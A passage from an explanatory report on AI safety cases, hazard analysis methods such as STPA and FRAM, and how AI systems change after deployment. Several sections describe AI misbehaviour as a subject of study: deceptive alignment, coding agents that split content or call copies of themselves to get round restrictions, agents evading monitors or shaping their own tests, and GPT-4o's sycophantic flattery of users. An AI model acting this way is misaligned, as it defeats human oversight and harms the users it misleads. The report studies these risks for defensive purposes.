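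A good argument can still leave more doubt than its authors expect. If a top claim depends on ten independent lower claims and the team is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 60% sure of the top claim, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. But Graydon and Holloway, cited by Bloomfield and Rushby, examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and found that all of them could give implausible results. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler approach, counting how many known defeaters a team has resolved. A score of three out of four is easy to understand, but the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add, and the unresolved one may be the most important.

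In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a published safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One of its claims was that monitoring would detect every novel attack within a day. The evidence for this claim had a defeater, and the safety case did not explain whether the problem would be fixed or accepted, a choice that Assurance 2.0 requires. But Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for acceptable doubt, so each organisation has to set its own. There is also little evidence yet that the stricter rules make systems safer. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in training engineers and managers, and presented countercases as an idea that still needed evaluation.

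### A critique of frontier AI safety cases

Bloomfield and Rushby complained in 2025 that people in AI weren't sceptical enough in how they used safety cases. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York followed with a detailed critique of the safety cases that researchers and companies have proposed for the most advanced models. The proposals cite the long use of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. The York researchers argue that this is a poor reason to adopt safety cases for AI if developers leave out the methods those industries rely on.

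Their main complaint is that most of the proposals start the safety case too late. Under these proposals, a developer argues that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found no dangerous behaviour. An aerospace company tests its engines, for example to see what a bird strike does to them, but its safety argument also covers design decisions made years earlier. For an AI model, those decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and which designs make the model's reasoning harder to follow. A developer who starts the safety case after training can only describe these choices, because changing them would by then be expensive.

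Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the arguments themselves. One template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Another influential proposal covers only catastrophes, which it defines by "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". A chatbot that flatters vulnerable users until some become ill would not be covered. Feakins and colleagues ask who decided on that limit, and whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage is large enough.

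Some of this criticism is harsh on a young field, and they acknowledge that several of the proposals mention the earlier stages of development, but their point about timing is still sound. The safety engineer at the pharmacy would have the same problem if she started her argument the day before the agent went live.

They propose that developers start managing risk during design and build the safety case from that work. Developers would identify hazardous events, remove the causes they can, reduce the remaining risks and log what they did. A named "risk owner" would then decide whether to accept the risk that is left. One of their examples is a model that could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The training data contains relevant science, which developers can't remove completely because there is too much data. They can train the model on human ratings so that it refuses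 dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, they can add deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Training on human ratings can also make a model more inclined to flatter people, so the risk owner has to decide whether to accept such side effects as well as the remaining risk.

The paper arranges these measures in a diagram under the claim that the model "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The diagram covers two hazardous events. One is help with such weapons, and the other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it has learned to hide its real aims. The diagram shows controls for each event during development, at release and afterwards. It is an illustration based on published research, not a safety case for a real model. Addressing two events could not establish such a broad claim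 without a reason to think there were no others.

The proposal is also hard to apply to the worst outcomes. Safety engineers usually assess risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a negligible probability would make the risk infinite. They therefore use a British legal principle that requires a company to reduce a risk until any further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no effort is disproportionate. Somebody still has to decide what probability of catastrophe is tolerable, and a safety case can only record that decision.

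### What developers had done by late 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their frontier safety frameworks before the York critique appeared. In Google DeepMind's early version, a safety case for certain dangerous capabilities had to show that the number of incidents would stay below a set level. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, found this puzzling because even one incident seems too many when the harms are this severe. They suggested a more sensible reading, in which an "incident" is an occasion when one safeguard has to act while others are still in reserve.

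On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before the company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

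Bu Shuqing describes the guidelines in more detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The safety documents cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model from other computers, and how it monitors the model during training. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the argument is valid.

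By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among processes the company had already introduced. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. This partly answers the complaint about timing, because the work starts during training. But the evidence for it is OpenAI's own description. The September guidelines treated a rigorous safety case as a distant goal, and seven weeks is very little time to reach it. Outsiders would have to read the arguments, or hear from auditors who had, to know how close the company has come.

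### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

A safety case for training a model can't cover what happens at the pharmacy. The model developer knows the training data, the test results and the differences between versions, but has never seen the pharmacy's queue of untyped prescriptions, and the pharmacy can't inspect the model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore leave the hazard analysis to whoever builds the application.

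McDermid and colleagues call the developer's work "upstream" safety and the deployer's "downstream" safety. They are cautious about analysing a part before anyone knows how it will be used. One of them advised on an electric motor for vehicles that could be mounted at each wheel, on the rear axle, or on the rear axle and at the front wheels. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its developer can study only typical ones.

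The most useful thing a developer can pass on is how the model fails. Developers know, for instance, that models may do worse when the inputs in use differ from those in training. A company that makes self-driving cars has to turn that general warning into specific questions, such as whether French and German road signs differ in ways that could confuse the car. The pharmacy could borrow the prompts of HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method in which a team asks how each part of a process might depart from what its designers intended:

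- Omission: the agent leaves a medicine out of an order.
- Commission: it orders something the customer did not request.
- Too much: it doubles the quantity.
- Other than: it orders a drug with a similar name.

The developer's test results could help the pharmacy judge which of these are likely, if the tests involved drug names. McDermid and colleagues say that connecting a model's general weaknesses to particular hazards still needs research.

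The pharmacy also needs to know how its safeguards were built. Suppose the agent misreads one drug name in fifty, and a second AI program that checks its orders does the same. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same name only once in 2,500 orders. But if both products use the same underlying model, they may misread the same names, and the rate of shared errors could be close to one in fifty. McDermid and colleagues give the same warning about different models that share training data. Only the suppliers can tell the pharmacy whether their products share a model or training data. The developer, in turn, should hear from the pharmacy if pharmacists keep catching the same wrong drug, because other customers may have nobody checking.

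McDermid and colleagues suggest combining these pieces in a modular safety case. The developer writes a module on the general-purpose model, its dangerous capabilities and its guardrails. Other modules cover any version adapted to a specific purpose and the wider system around it. The pharmacy could then rely on the developer's module without repeating the tests, as long as the module includes the conditions under which its claims hold.

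The EU's AI Act divides legal duties along similar lines. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage the risks, keep technical documents, design the system so that people can oversee it, and write instructions that cover its accuracy and known dangers. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data it controls is suitable. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the provider and stop using the system if it appears dangerous. The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems, among others.

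A deployer can take on the provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, modifying it substantially, or changing its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the pharmacy built its agent on a bought model, it would be both provider and deployer, although a simple refill agent might not count as high-risk.

Under separate rules, companies that make general-purpose models must give businesses that build on a model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The minimum the Act lists includes the model's intended tasks, input formats and training data, but not error rates for any particular use, so the pharmacy would have to negotiate for those or measure them. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies that process to models it has released and,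 in some cases, to models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. The Act requires extensive documentation, but it doesn't require anyone to combine the provider's and deployer's parts into one safety case.

### The Nimrod and paper safety

A safety case can also become paperwork written to reach a conclusion that everyone has already accepted. The best-known example is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. After the aircraft refuelled in the air, leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe, and it caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

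The aircraft had a safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote it with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to a summary of the review on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that BAE charged several hundred thousand pounds for the work. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and very few people there knew the document existed. It left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed XV230. It also did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel ran close to pipes at 400 degrees. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

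Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so the safety case became a "tick-box" exercise. The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This isn't certain, but fuel beside a very hot pipe was a fairly obvious danger.

People usually make this complaint about checklists, but here it is about safety cases, which were supposed to improve on them. Critics have also raised it about safety cases for AI. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team whose job is to argue that a model is safe may well stop looking for problems once it has a convincing argument.

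Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended that the services write them in-house, keep them short, and give front-line crews and engineers a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to slides from Britain's military aviation regulator (UK MAA, 2014).

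Defenders of safety cases usually propose independent challenge as a remedy. The Nimrod nominally had this, but The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that one adviser signed off BAE reports, or approved their signing off, without reading them. An independent reviewer therefore needs time to read, enough knowledge to object and the power to refuse sign-off. OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes partly meet these needs. However, the reviewers it lists are senior staff of a company that wants the training run to succeed, so the auditors' check would be more credible if the auditors came from outside the company.

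Recording doubts helps only if an open doubt can stop the approval. The Nimrod's safety case already listed unresolved risks when officials signed it. Under Assurance 2.0, the case would have been unfinished until someone answered each doubt or openly accepted it. Officials could still have accepted the fire risk, but one of them would have had to be named as responsible for that decision. The hospital's safety case adds a time limit so that a small trial isn't treated as permanent proof.

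Deliberately searching for evidence against the claim addresses wishful thinking more directly. Feakins and colleagues object to one version, in which reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case. They say that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases. But the regulator's list shows that the rejected recommendation was only to change the name, which has little bearing on whether a second team should argue the other side. Ibrahim Habli, a co-author of the paper, had earlier written with McDermid and Jia that letting a red team present a risk case to regulators "might have considerable merit". Bloomfield and Rushby raise the more practical difficulty that a fully independent team may structure its argument so differently that many of its objections miss the point.

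The hospital could try a countercase by asking a night nurse and a doctor from another unit to spend a day arguing, from the ward's own records, that the alert delays treatment. If they found a baby whose doctor had waited because the screen showed no alert, the unit would have to investigate that delay before relying on its top claim.

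## Whether system analysis finds more, and how far it can be trusted

The hospital's safety case depends on its hazard analysis having found every way the alert could delay treatment. The analysts cannot confirm this themselves, because they don't know what they missed. Supporters of STPA say it finds dangers that older methods overlook. Several researchers have tested this claim by applying STPA and an older method to the same system.

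### Comparisons outside AI

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system, using STPA for one, FMEA for another and fault tree analysis for the third. For each task, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to list the requirements that the software must meet for the system to be safe.

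| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Groups using STPA reported about 36% more requirements than groups using FMEA but took 23% longer, and both differences were statistically significant. Per hour, the STPA groups reported only about 10% more. They used nearly all of the two hours available and might have found more with extra time.

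The first column adds up to 100%, which suggests that either no two methods led to the same requirement or the researchers counted shared requirements twice. The scores therefore do not show how much the lists overlapped. The scores also measure each method against the other two rather than against a known set of dangers, and a group could raise its score by listing trivial requirements. Each method produced only three group lists, and most of the students were new to safety analysis. The research group also develops software for STPA, although the students did not know its hypotheses.

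Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, were less favourable to STPA. They studied a system that warns a driver about an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. Sulaman had published an STPA of this system in 2014. The team carried out an FMEA of it, compared the two qualitatively and concluded that they "deliver similar analysis results".

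Their FMEA considered software defects, errors at the interfaces between components, and timing, as well as broken parts. An FMEA team that looks for such problems can evidently find many of them. But the researchers had already studied this system with STPA, and may have used some of what they learned in the FMEA.

Some of the most favourable results come from people who developed STPA. Leveson and her colleagues compared it with a standard aerospace procedure that includes FMEA and fault trees. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson's team reported that STPA identified hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the procedure missed, particularly those involving software and people. Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019), in *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, compared STPA with FMEA on a radiotherapy system and judged STPA effective. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

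Other favourable reports are second-hand. Kim's slides describe an experiment by the Japanese space agency on an unmanned spacecraft, in which STPA found everything in the fault tree analysis, along with further scenarios involving design flaws and software errors. In a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari wrote that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed.

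The spacecraft result is useful because it also addresses what STPA might have missed. However, when a team analyses a system that others have already studied, some of its new findings may come from having new people look at the system rather than from STPA. To find out how many, a second team would have to analyse the same system using fault trees.

Some engineers who accept that the older methods miss hazards would still rather improve them. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message to a system safety mailing list responding to the aerospace comparison, argues that people could do much better with "incremental improvements" and would not need to learn a whole new model. Its main complaint is that engineers have no reliable way to check whether a completed FMEA or fault tree is adequate. STPA has more internal checks, such as the links from every unsafe action to a loss, but they cannot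 reveal a danger that nobody connected to the system.

### Google's experience

In the conference talk *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), three Google employees say the company first used STPA in 2020. Their main example is a design for showing road closures on Google Maps. Other organisations send Google lists of closed roads, and software compares each new list with the previous one and sends only the differences to the map.

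Suppose 25th Street closes but the update never reaches the map. The next list still includes 25th Street, so the software finds no change from the last list and doesn't resend the update, and the map keeps showing the street as open. The software treats the last list as the map's current state, but it gets no feedback from the map to confirm this. The STPA found the flaw while the system was still a design document, and the engineers changed the design. Klein and colleagues report that the work took 26 engineer-hours and estimate that the same flaw would have taken months to deal with in production.

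Google's article *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by USENIX, describes an actual outage. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running.) Google has software that reduces a service's computing quota if the service regularly uses less than it is allowed. In 2021 this software received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. It waited several weeks before making the cut so that staff could intervene, but nobody received a message that a cut was pending, and the service lost its resources.

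The pharmacy's queue of untyped prescriptions has the same weakness. Engineers had concentrated on how the quota software made decisions and paid less attention to the information it used. Google's engineers say STPA often reveals this kind of gap, because analysts must draw the feedback as well as the commands. They report finding hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, and each analysis took a few engineer-weeks.

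These accounts come from employees who promote STPA inside Google. They omit how many of the scenarios would have caused an outage and how many an ordinary design review would have caught. An experienced reviewer might well have asked what happens when a map update fails. The quota analysis also had the benefit of hindsight. The Maps case is stronger evidence because engineers identified the flaw in advance and acted on it, but no second team used another method for comparison.

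### Three methods applied to an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a generic AI company that uses its own coding agent. The agent writes and runs code inside the company, perhaps including code used to train or monitor later AI models. They were concerned that staff might become unable to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They built their model of the company from public documents, mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and applied three methods to it.

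STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) asks whether an organisation's stated plan for controlling a system is complete. Analysts normally start with a document that describes how the system will operate. AI companies do not publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote their own from safety frameworks, other company reports and laws. For each control, they asked who uses it, what authority that person has and what feedback comes back. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For four actions, the public documents named nobody to carry them out:

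- keeping access policies up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the agent's work
- reporting incidents

The documents also name someone who can expand the agent's use before an audit is complete, but nobody who can reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have people who do all of this without saying so publicly. They consider the gap in risk assessments and summaries especially important because California law requires both.

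The researchers then used STPA to look for ways control could fail. In one of their examples, the safety team shuts down the agent after it has already done harm. The team may have noticed the problem in time but had to wait for approval, or the alert may have sat in a queue. Everyone could follow the procedure and still act too late. OpenAI has described a system that reviews its internal coding agents within about 30 minutes, and an agent can change a lot of code in that time.

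FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) asks whether normal variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous result. Analysts divide the work into functions and mark where the output of one affects another. Carlucci and colleagues used six functions, including giving the agent a task, reviewing its code and setting company policy. They found four patterns:

- Several controls loosen together. Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and leave review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows.
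- The company installs a new model overnight, but its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- The agent's work gradually fills the codebase, including the tests, so staff increasingly judge new code by standards that the agent helped to set.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code, and confirms what the agent meant to do without judging the code independently.

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone would not have produced these findings. That is true, but model tests are a weak comparison because they aren't meant to show who can order a pause. A better comparison would be an auditor with a good checklist. An auditor using NIST's entry on who can switch off an AI system would readily find one of the four missing roles. It is harder to think of a standard item that would reveal the pattern in which the agent influences its own tests.

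Another limit of the study is that public documents describe how people are supposed to work, while FRAM is designed to examine what they really do. The researchers could not check whether any pattern occurs at a real company, and they chose not to rank their findings without operational data. They also used language models to help read documents and suggest scenarios and patterns. They reviewed the output but warn that this could have skewed what they considered. They discarded two patterns, one because it was unrealistic under the controls they had assumed and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. The remaining findings are best treated as questions for a company to investigate with its own records.

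### Disagreement between analysts

Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to draw different control structures from the same documents and list different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods and say that the written analysis at least lets readers scrutinise each judgement. For example, a reader of the sepsis analysis can see that its four losses leave out the parents' distress, though it is harder to notice that a whole part of the ward is missing from the analysis.

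An organisation can learn something from disagreement if two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 40 real loss scenarios at the pharmacy, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it was equally likely to find any scenario, its 30 are also about half of the total:

Estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 50 different scenarios, so about ten are still missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. For hazard analysis the estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones. The estimate is still more informative than one team's confidence in its own list.

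### Probabilities and long lists

Another objection is that STPA doesn't calculate probabilities, so a manager with money for one repair gets little help choosing which to make. Carlucci and colleagues considered methods that do calculate them. Analysts can estimate the risk of some cyberattacks by dividing them into known steps and using decades of data on attackers. Loss of control over an AI agent has no established set of steps and no history of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so any precise figure would be largely a guess.

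FMEA's priority scores can mislead. In the version Sulaman and colleagues used, the analyst scores each fault from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, then multiplies the scores. A frequent fault with no impact can therefore get the same priority (1 × 5 × 5 = 25) as a rare fault that could cause a fatal crash (5 × 1 × 5 = 25). As printed, their detectability scale also gives higher scores to faults that are easier to detect, which seems backwards.

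Some organisations have data that could fill this gap. The pharmacy can count how many prescriptions wait more than a day to be typed in, and how many customers order refills during that time. Once STPA has identified the scenario, the engineer could use these records to help estimate how often it happens.

A related problem is the number of findings. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions, because each of the four standard questions could yield one for every control action. Each unsafe control action could have four types of loss scenario, making 320 scenarios in total, which is a lot for a small team. They say the number can grow exponentially, but by their own figures it grows in proportion to the number of control actions,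 with 16 scenarios for each.

Klein and colleagues deal with this by plotting possible fixes according to effort and impact. High-impact fixes are "quick wins" if they take little effort and larger projects if they take a lot. The pharmacy could also start with scenarios that might injure a patient and leave those that only waste time for later. One repair may remove several scenarios, as when new prescriptions go directly into the customer's record. But the rankings are judgements, and a team in a hurry may rate a difficult repair as having little impact.

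### Cost and skill

The time needed for an STPA depends on how thorough it is. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a company programme that trains staff to use generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, or about 50 hours of combined time. The slides describe the result as accurate but "not exhaustive". An analysis of that size would fit easily within the pharmacy engineer's six weeks.

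Finding people who can do the work well may be harder. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a two-day class in which seven employees drew control structures for seven different systems. The instructors struggled to teach them how much detail to include, and to learn enough about every system to give useful advice. Google later offered a three-day workshop on all four steps. Only about half of those who registered for the first one came, and most attendees so far did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

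By contrast, most staff surveyed after Madagascar's three-day surgical checklist course said they always used the whole list. The groups and measures differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast supports the view that checklists are easier to spread. Google responded with short recorded lessons. Employees then work on their own systems before an expert joins them. Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* also discusses adapting the method to make it more practical for commercial software.

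The pharmacy could hire an experienced analyst for a few days. The engineer, the pharmacist and the staff who type in prescriptions would supply the local knowledge, and the analyst would keep them from skipping steps. This would cost more than downloading a list, and the pharmacy would depend on someone outside the company whenever the system changed.

### Deliberate opposition

Engineers developed these methods mainly to prevent accidents. Attacks differ from accidents because an attacker looks for the weakest point and changes approach when someone strengthens it. An AI agent that tries to get around its safeguards could do the same.

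STPA can handle some of this because its constraints don't depend on anyone's motives. A rule that the agent must not delete the monitoring records covers both accidental and deliberate deletion. Carlucci and colleagues note that OpenAI's monitors have flagged internal agents for splitting up content or calling other copies of the same model to get around restrictions. An analyst who knows this can ask whether the safety team would still receive an alert in such cases, and might then require a separate log that the agent cannot change.

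Security specialists have also extended STPA and developed alternatives. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson and Glomsrud, 2018) compared STPA combined with its security extension, STPA-Sec, with two other methods that cover both accidents and attacks. Such methods prompt analysts to consider an intelligent opponent.

FRAM has a more basic difficulty, because it assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues say that an agent strategically evading its monitors would violate this assumption, though none of their four patterns requires such an agent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* does not fully cover systems with several AI agents or AI that modifies its own training, and it leaves open whether the approach would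 work for artificial general intelligence. For these systems, an analysis also needs people who actively try to defeat the controls.

### Language models as analysts

STPA takes a lot of work, so several researchers have given part of it to language models. In the approach of Raeisdanaei and colleagues, people define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The model receives the diagram and suggests unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. An engineer then dismisses the wrong suggestions and adds missing ones.

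Raeisdanaei and colleagues report high accuracy, but they tested the approach on an example from Leveson and Thomas's handbook, which is public, so the model may have encountered the example in training. The share of suggestions that an engineer accepts also doesn't measure how many dangers the model missed. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite earlier studies of older models. One team judged fewer than half of the outputs correct, and another judged about half correct. Newer models probably do better, but someone still has to check their work, and an engineer may become careless by the 300th suggestion, as a doctor may after too many false alarms.

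Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to the assistant itself. They pointed out that it can cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their tool includes several protections:

1. For every control action, the tool creates a space for each of the four types of unsafe action. The model must fill the space or explain why that type does not apply.
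2. Eight automatic checks look for problems such as vague wording, unverified standards and missing links.
3. If the engineer uses more than one model, the tool compares their analyses.
4. The tool blocks the PDF and email versions of the report while errors remain, unless the engineer records a reason for overriding the block. She can always read the draft.
5. A log records every request to a model, so others can trace how the tool produced an entry.

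These protections mainly catch errors of form, so a constraint can be specific and properly linked but still wrong about how nurses work on a particular ward. Tetteh and colleagues tested the tool's written rules on 20 prompts designed to cause unsafe behaviour. The average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect. This is evidence that the rules improve the assistant's behaviour, but not that the tool finds more of the important hazards.

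Their work on comparing models also shows how hard it is to measure disagreement. An early version of the tool reported complete disagreement when two models used different names for the same controllers. The team then changed the tool to compare the words in each pair of entries. It divides the number of shared words by the total number of distinct words across both entries, and counts a result above 0.4 as a match.

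The invented entries "doctor orders test late" and "physician delays blood test" describe nearly the same problem, but they share only one of their seven distinct words, so they score about 0.14 and count as different. When Tetteh and colleagues compared meanings instead, the match rates were 43 to 61 percentage points higher. A researcher could therefore make two analysts seem to agree or disagree by choosing how to match their findings. Agreement between models is also weak reassurance if they share training data.

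### A fair comparison for AI

None of these studies compares STPA with a checklist on the same AI system. In earlier work, Rismani and her colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to text-to-image models, but FMEA is also a hazard analysis method, not a checklist. A fair test would have to apply STPA and a checklist to the same system, with the same information and amount of time.

Researchers could build a copy of the pharmacy's system and plant flaws in it. Some would be in the model, such as confusion between similar drug names. Others would depend on several parts of the system, such as the delay in typing up prescriptions. The researchers would randomly assign teams to use a published checklist, STPA, or the checklist followed by STPA. Training would count towards each team's hours. Several teams would use each approach to show how much results varied between them.

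Specialists who did not know which approach had produced each finding would judge whether it was real and how much harm it could do. The planted flaws would provide a known total, which the Stuttgart experiment lacked. But they could include only dangers that the researchers had already imagined, so the researchers should also have teams analyse real AI systems before launch, keep the findings sealed, and compare them with the incidents and near misses of the following year. The researchers would still need to tell operators about any serious danger immediately, and fixing it would prevent some of the incidents that the study was meant to count.

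The pharmacy's engineer should start with her list if teams with the checklist found nearly all the serious flaws in much less time, but with STPA if those teams repeatedly missed flaws like the one involving the prescription queue.

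## What changes after deployment, and how an analysis can keep up

Whichever method the pharmacy's engineer uses, her results describe the AI system on the day she finishes. A month later, the developer may have replaced the model, and the pharmacist may have stopped reading every order closely. Her analysis depends on assumptions about how the system works and how people use it, so changes like these can make it wrong.

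### Five kinds of change

This table gives an invented example of each kind of change at the pharmacy.

| What changes | Example | Assumption it can break |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer releases a version that asks customers fewer questions | The test results describe the model in use |
| Instructions and tools | The agent gains a tool for cancelling orders | The control structure shows every action the agent can take |
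| Users' habits | Customers start asking whether two medicines are safe together | People use the agent only to order refills |
| Operators' practice | The pharmacist approves orders in batches | A pharmacist checks each order against the prescription |
| The environment | A drug shortage forces doctors to change many prescriptions at once | New prescriptions arrive at the usual rate |

When someone decides to install a new model or add a tool, the change has a date and a person who can warn others. Habits, working practices and the environment often change slowly without anyone deciding that they should, as when customers begin to trust the agent with medical questions. Staff may not notice these changes until they measure something.

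One change can also lead to another. If a faster model lets the agent take twice as many orders, the pharmacist may start approving them in batches to keep up.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and everyone had the new version by the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and pushed them towards rash decisions.

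OpenAI explained the failure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had done well in most checks before release. Its results on standard sets of test questions, including those about behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group using the new version with those of other users, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.

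Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who comments on AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the human testers.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model for good answers during training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

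A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but people can like answers that harm them. The A/B test had the same weakness because it also relied mainly on user preferences, so OpenAI had used similar feedback to train the model and to approve it. An analyst who had drawn this feedback on a control structure might have asked how the company would learn about answers that were pleasant but harmful, though that question is much easier to ask in hindsight.

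Users' habits had changed too. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before. Flattery matters more in these conversations, where a user may be deciding whether to leave a marriage, than in tasks like fixing a spreadsheet.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions included in every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

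OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even when other results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testers, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and explain even subtle updates to users. This account comes from the company's own review, so outsiders cannot tell from it how well the new process works.

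### A sepsis model in the pandemic

In 2020, the patients at American hospitals changed while the model behind a sepsis alert stayed the same. Hundreds of hospitals have used the alert, which is made by Epic, a company that sells electronic health records. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

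*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

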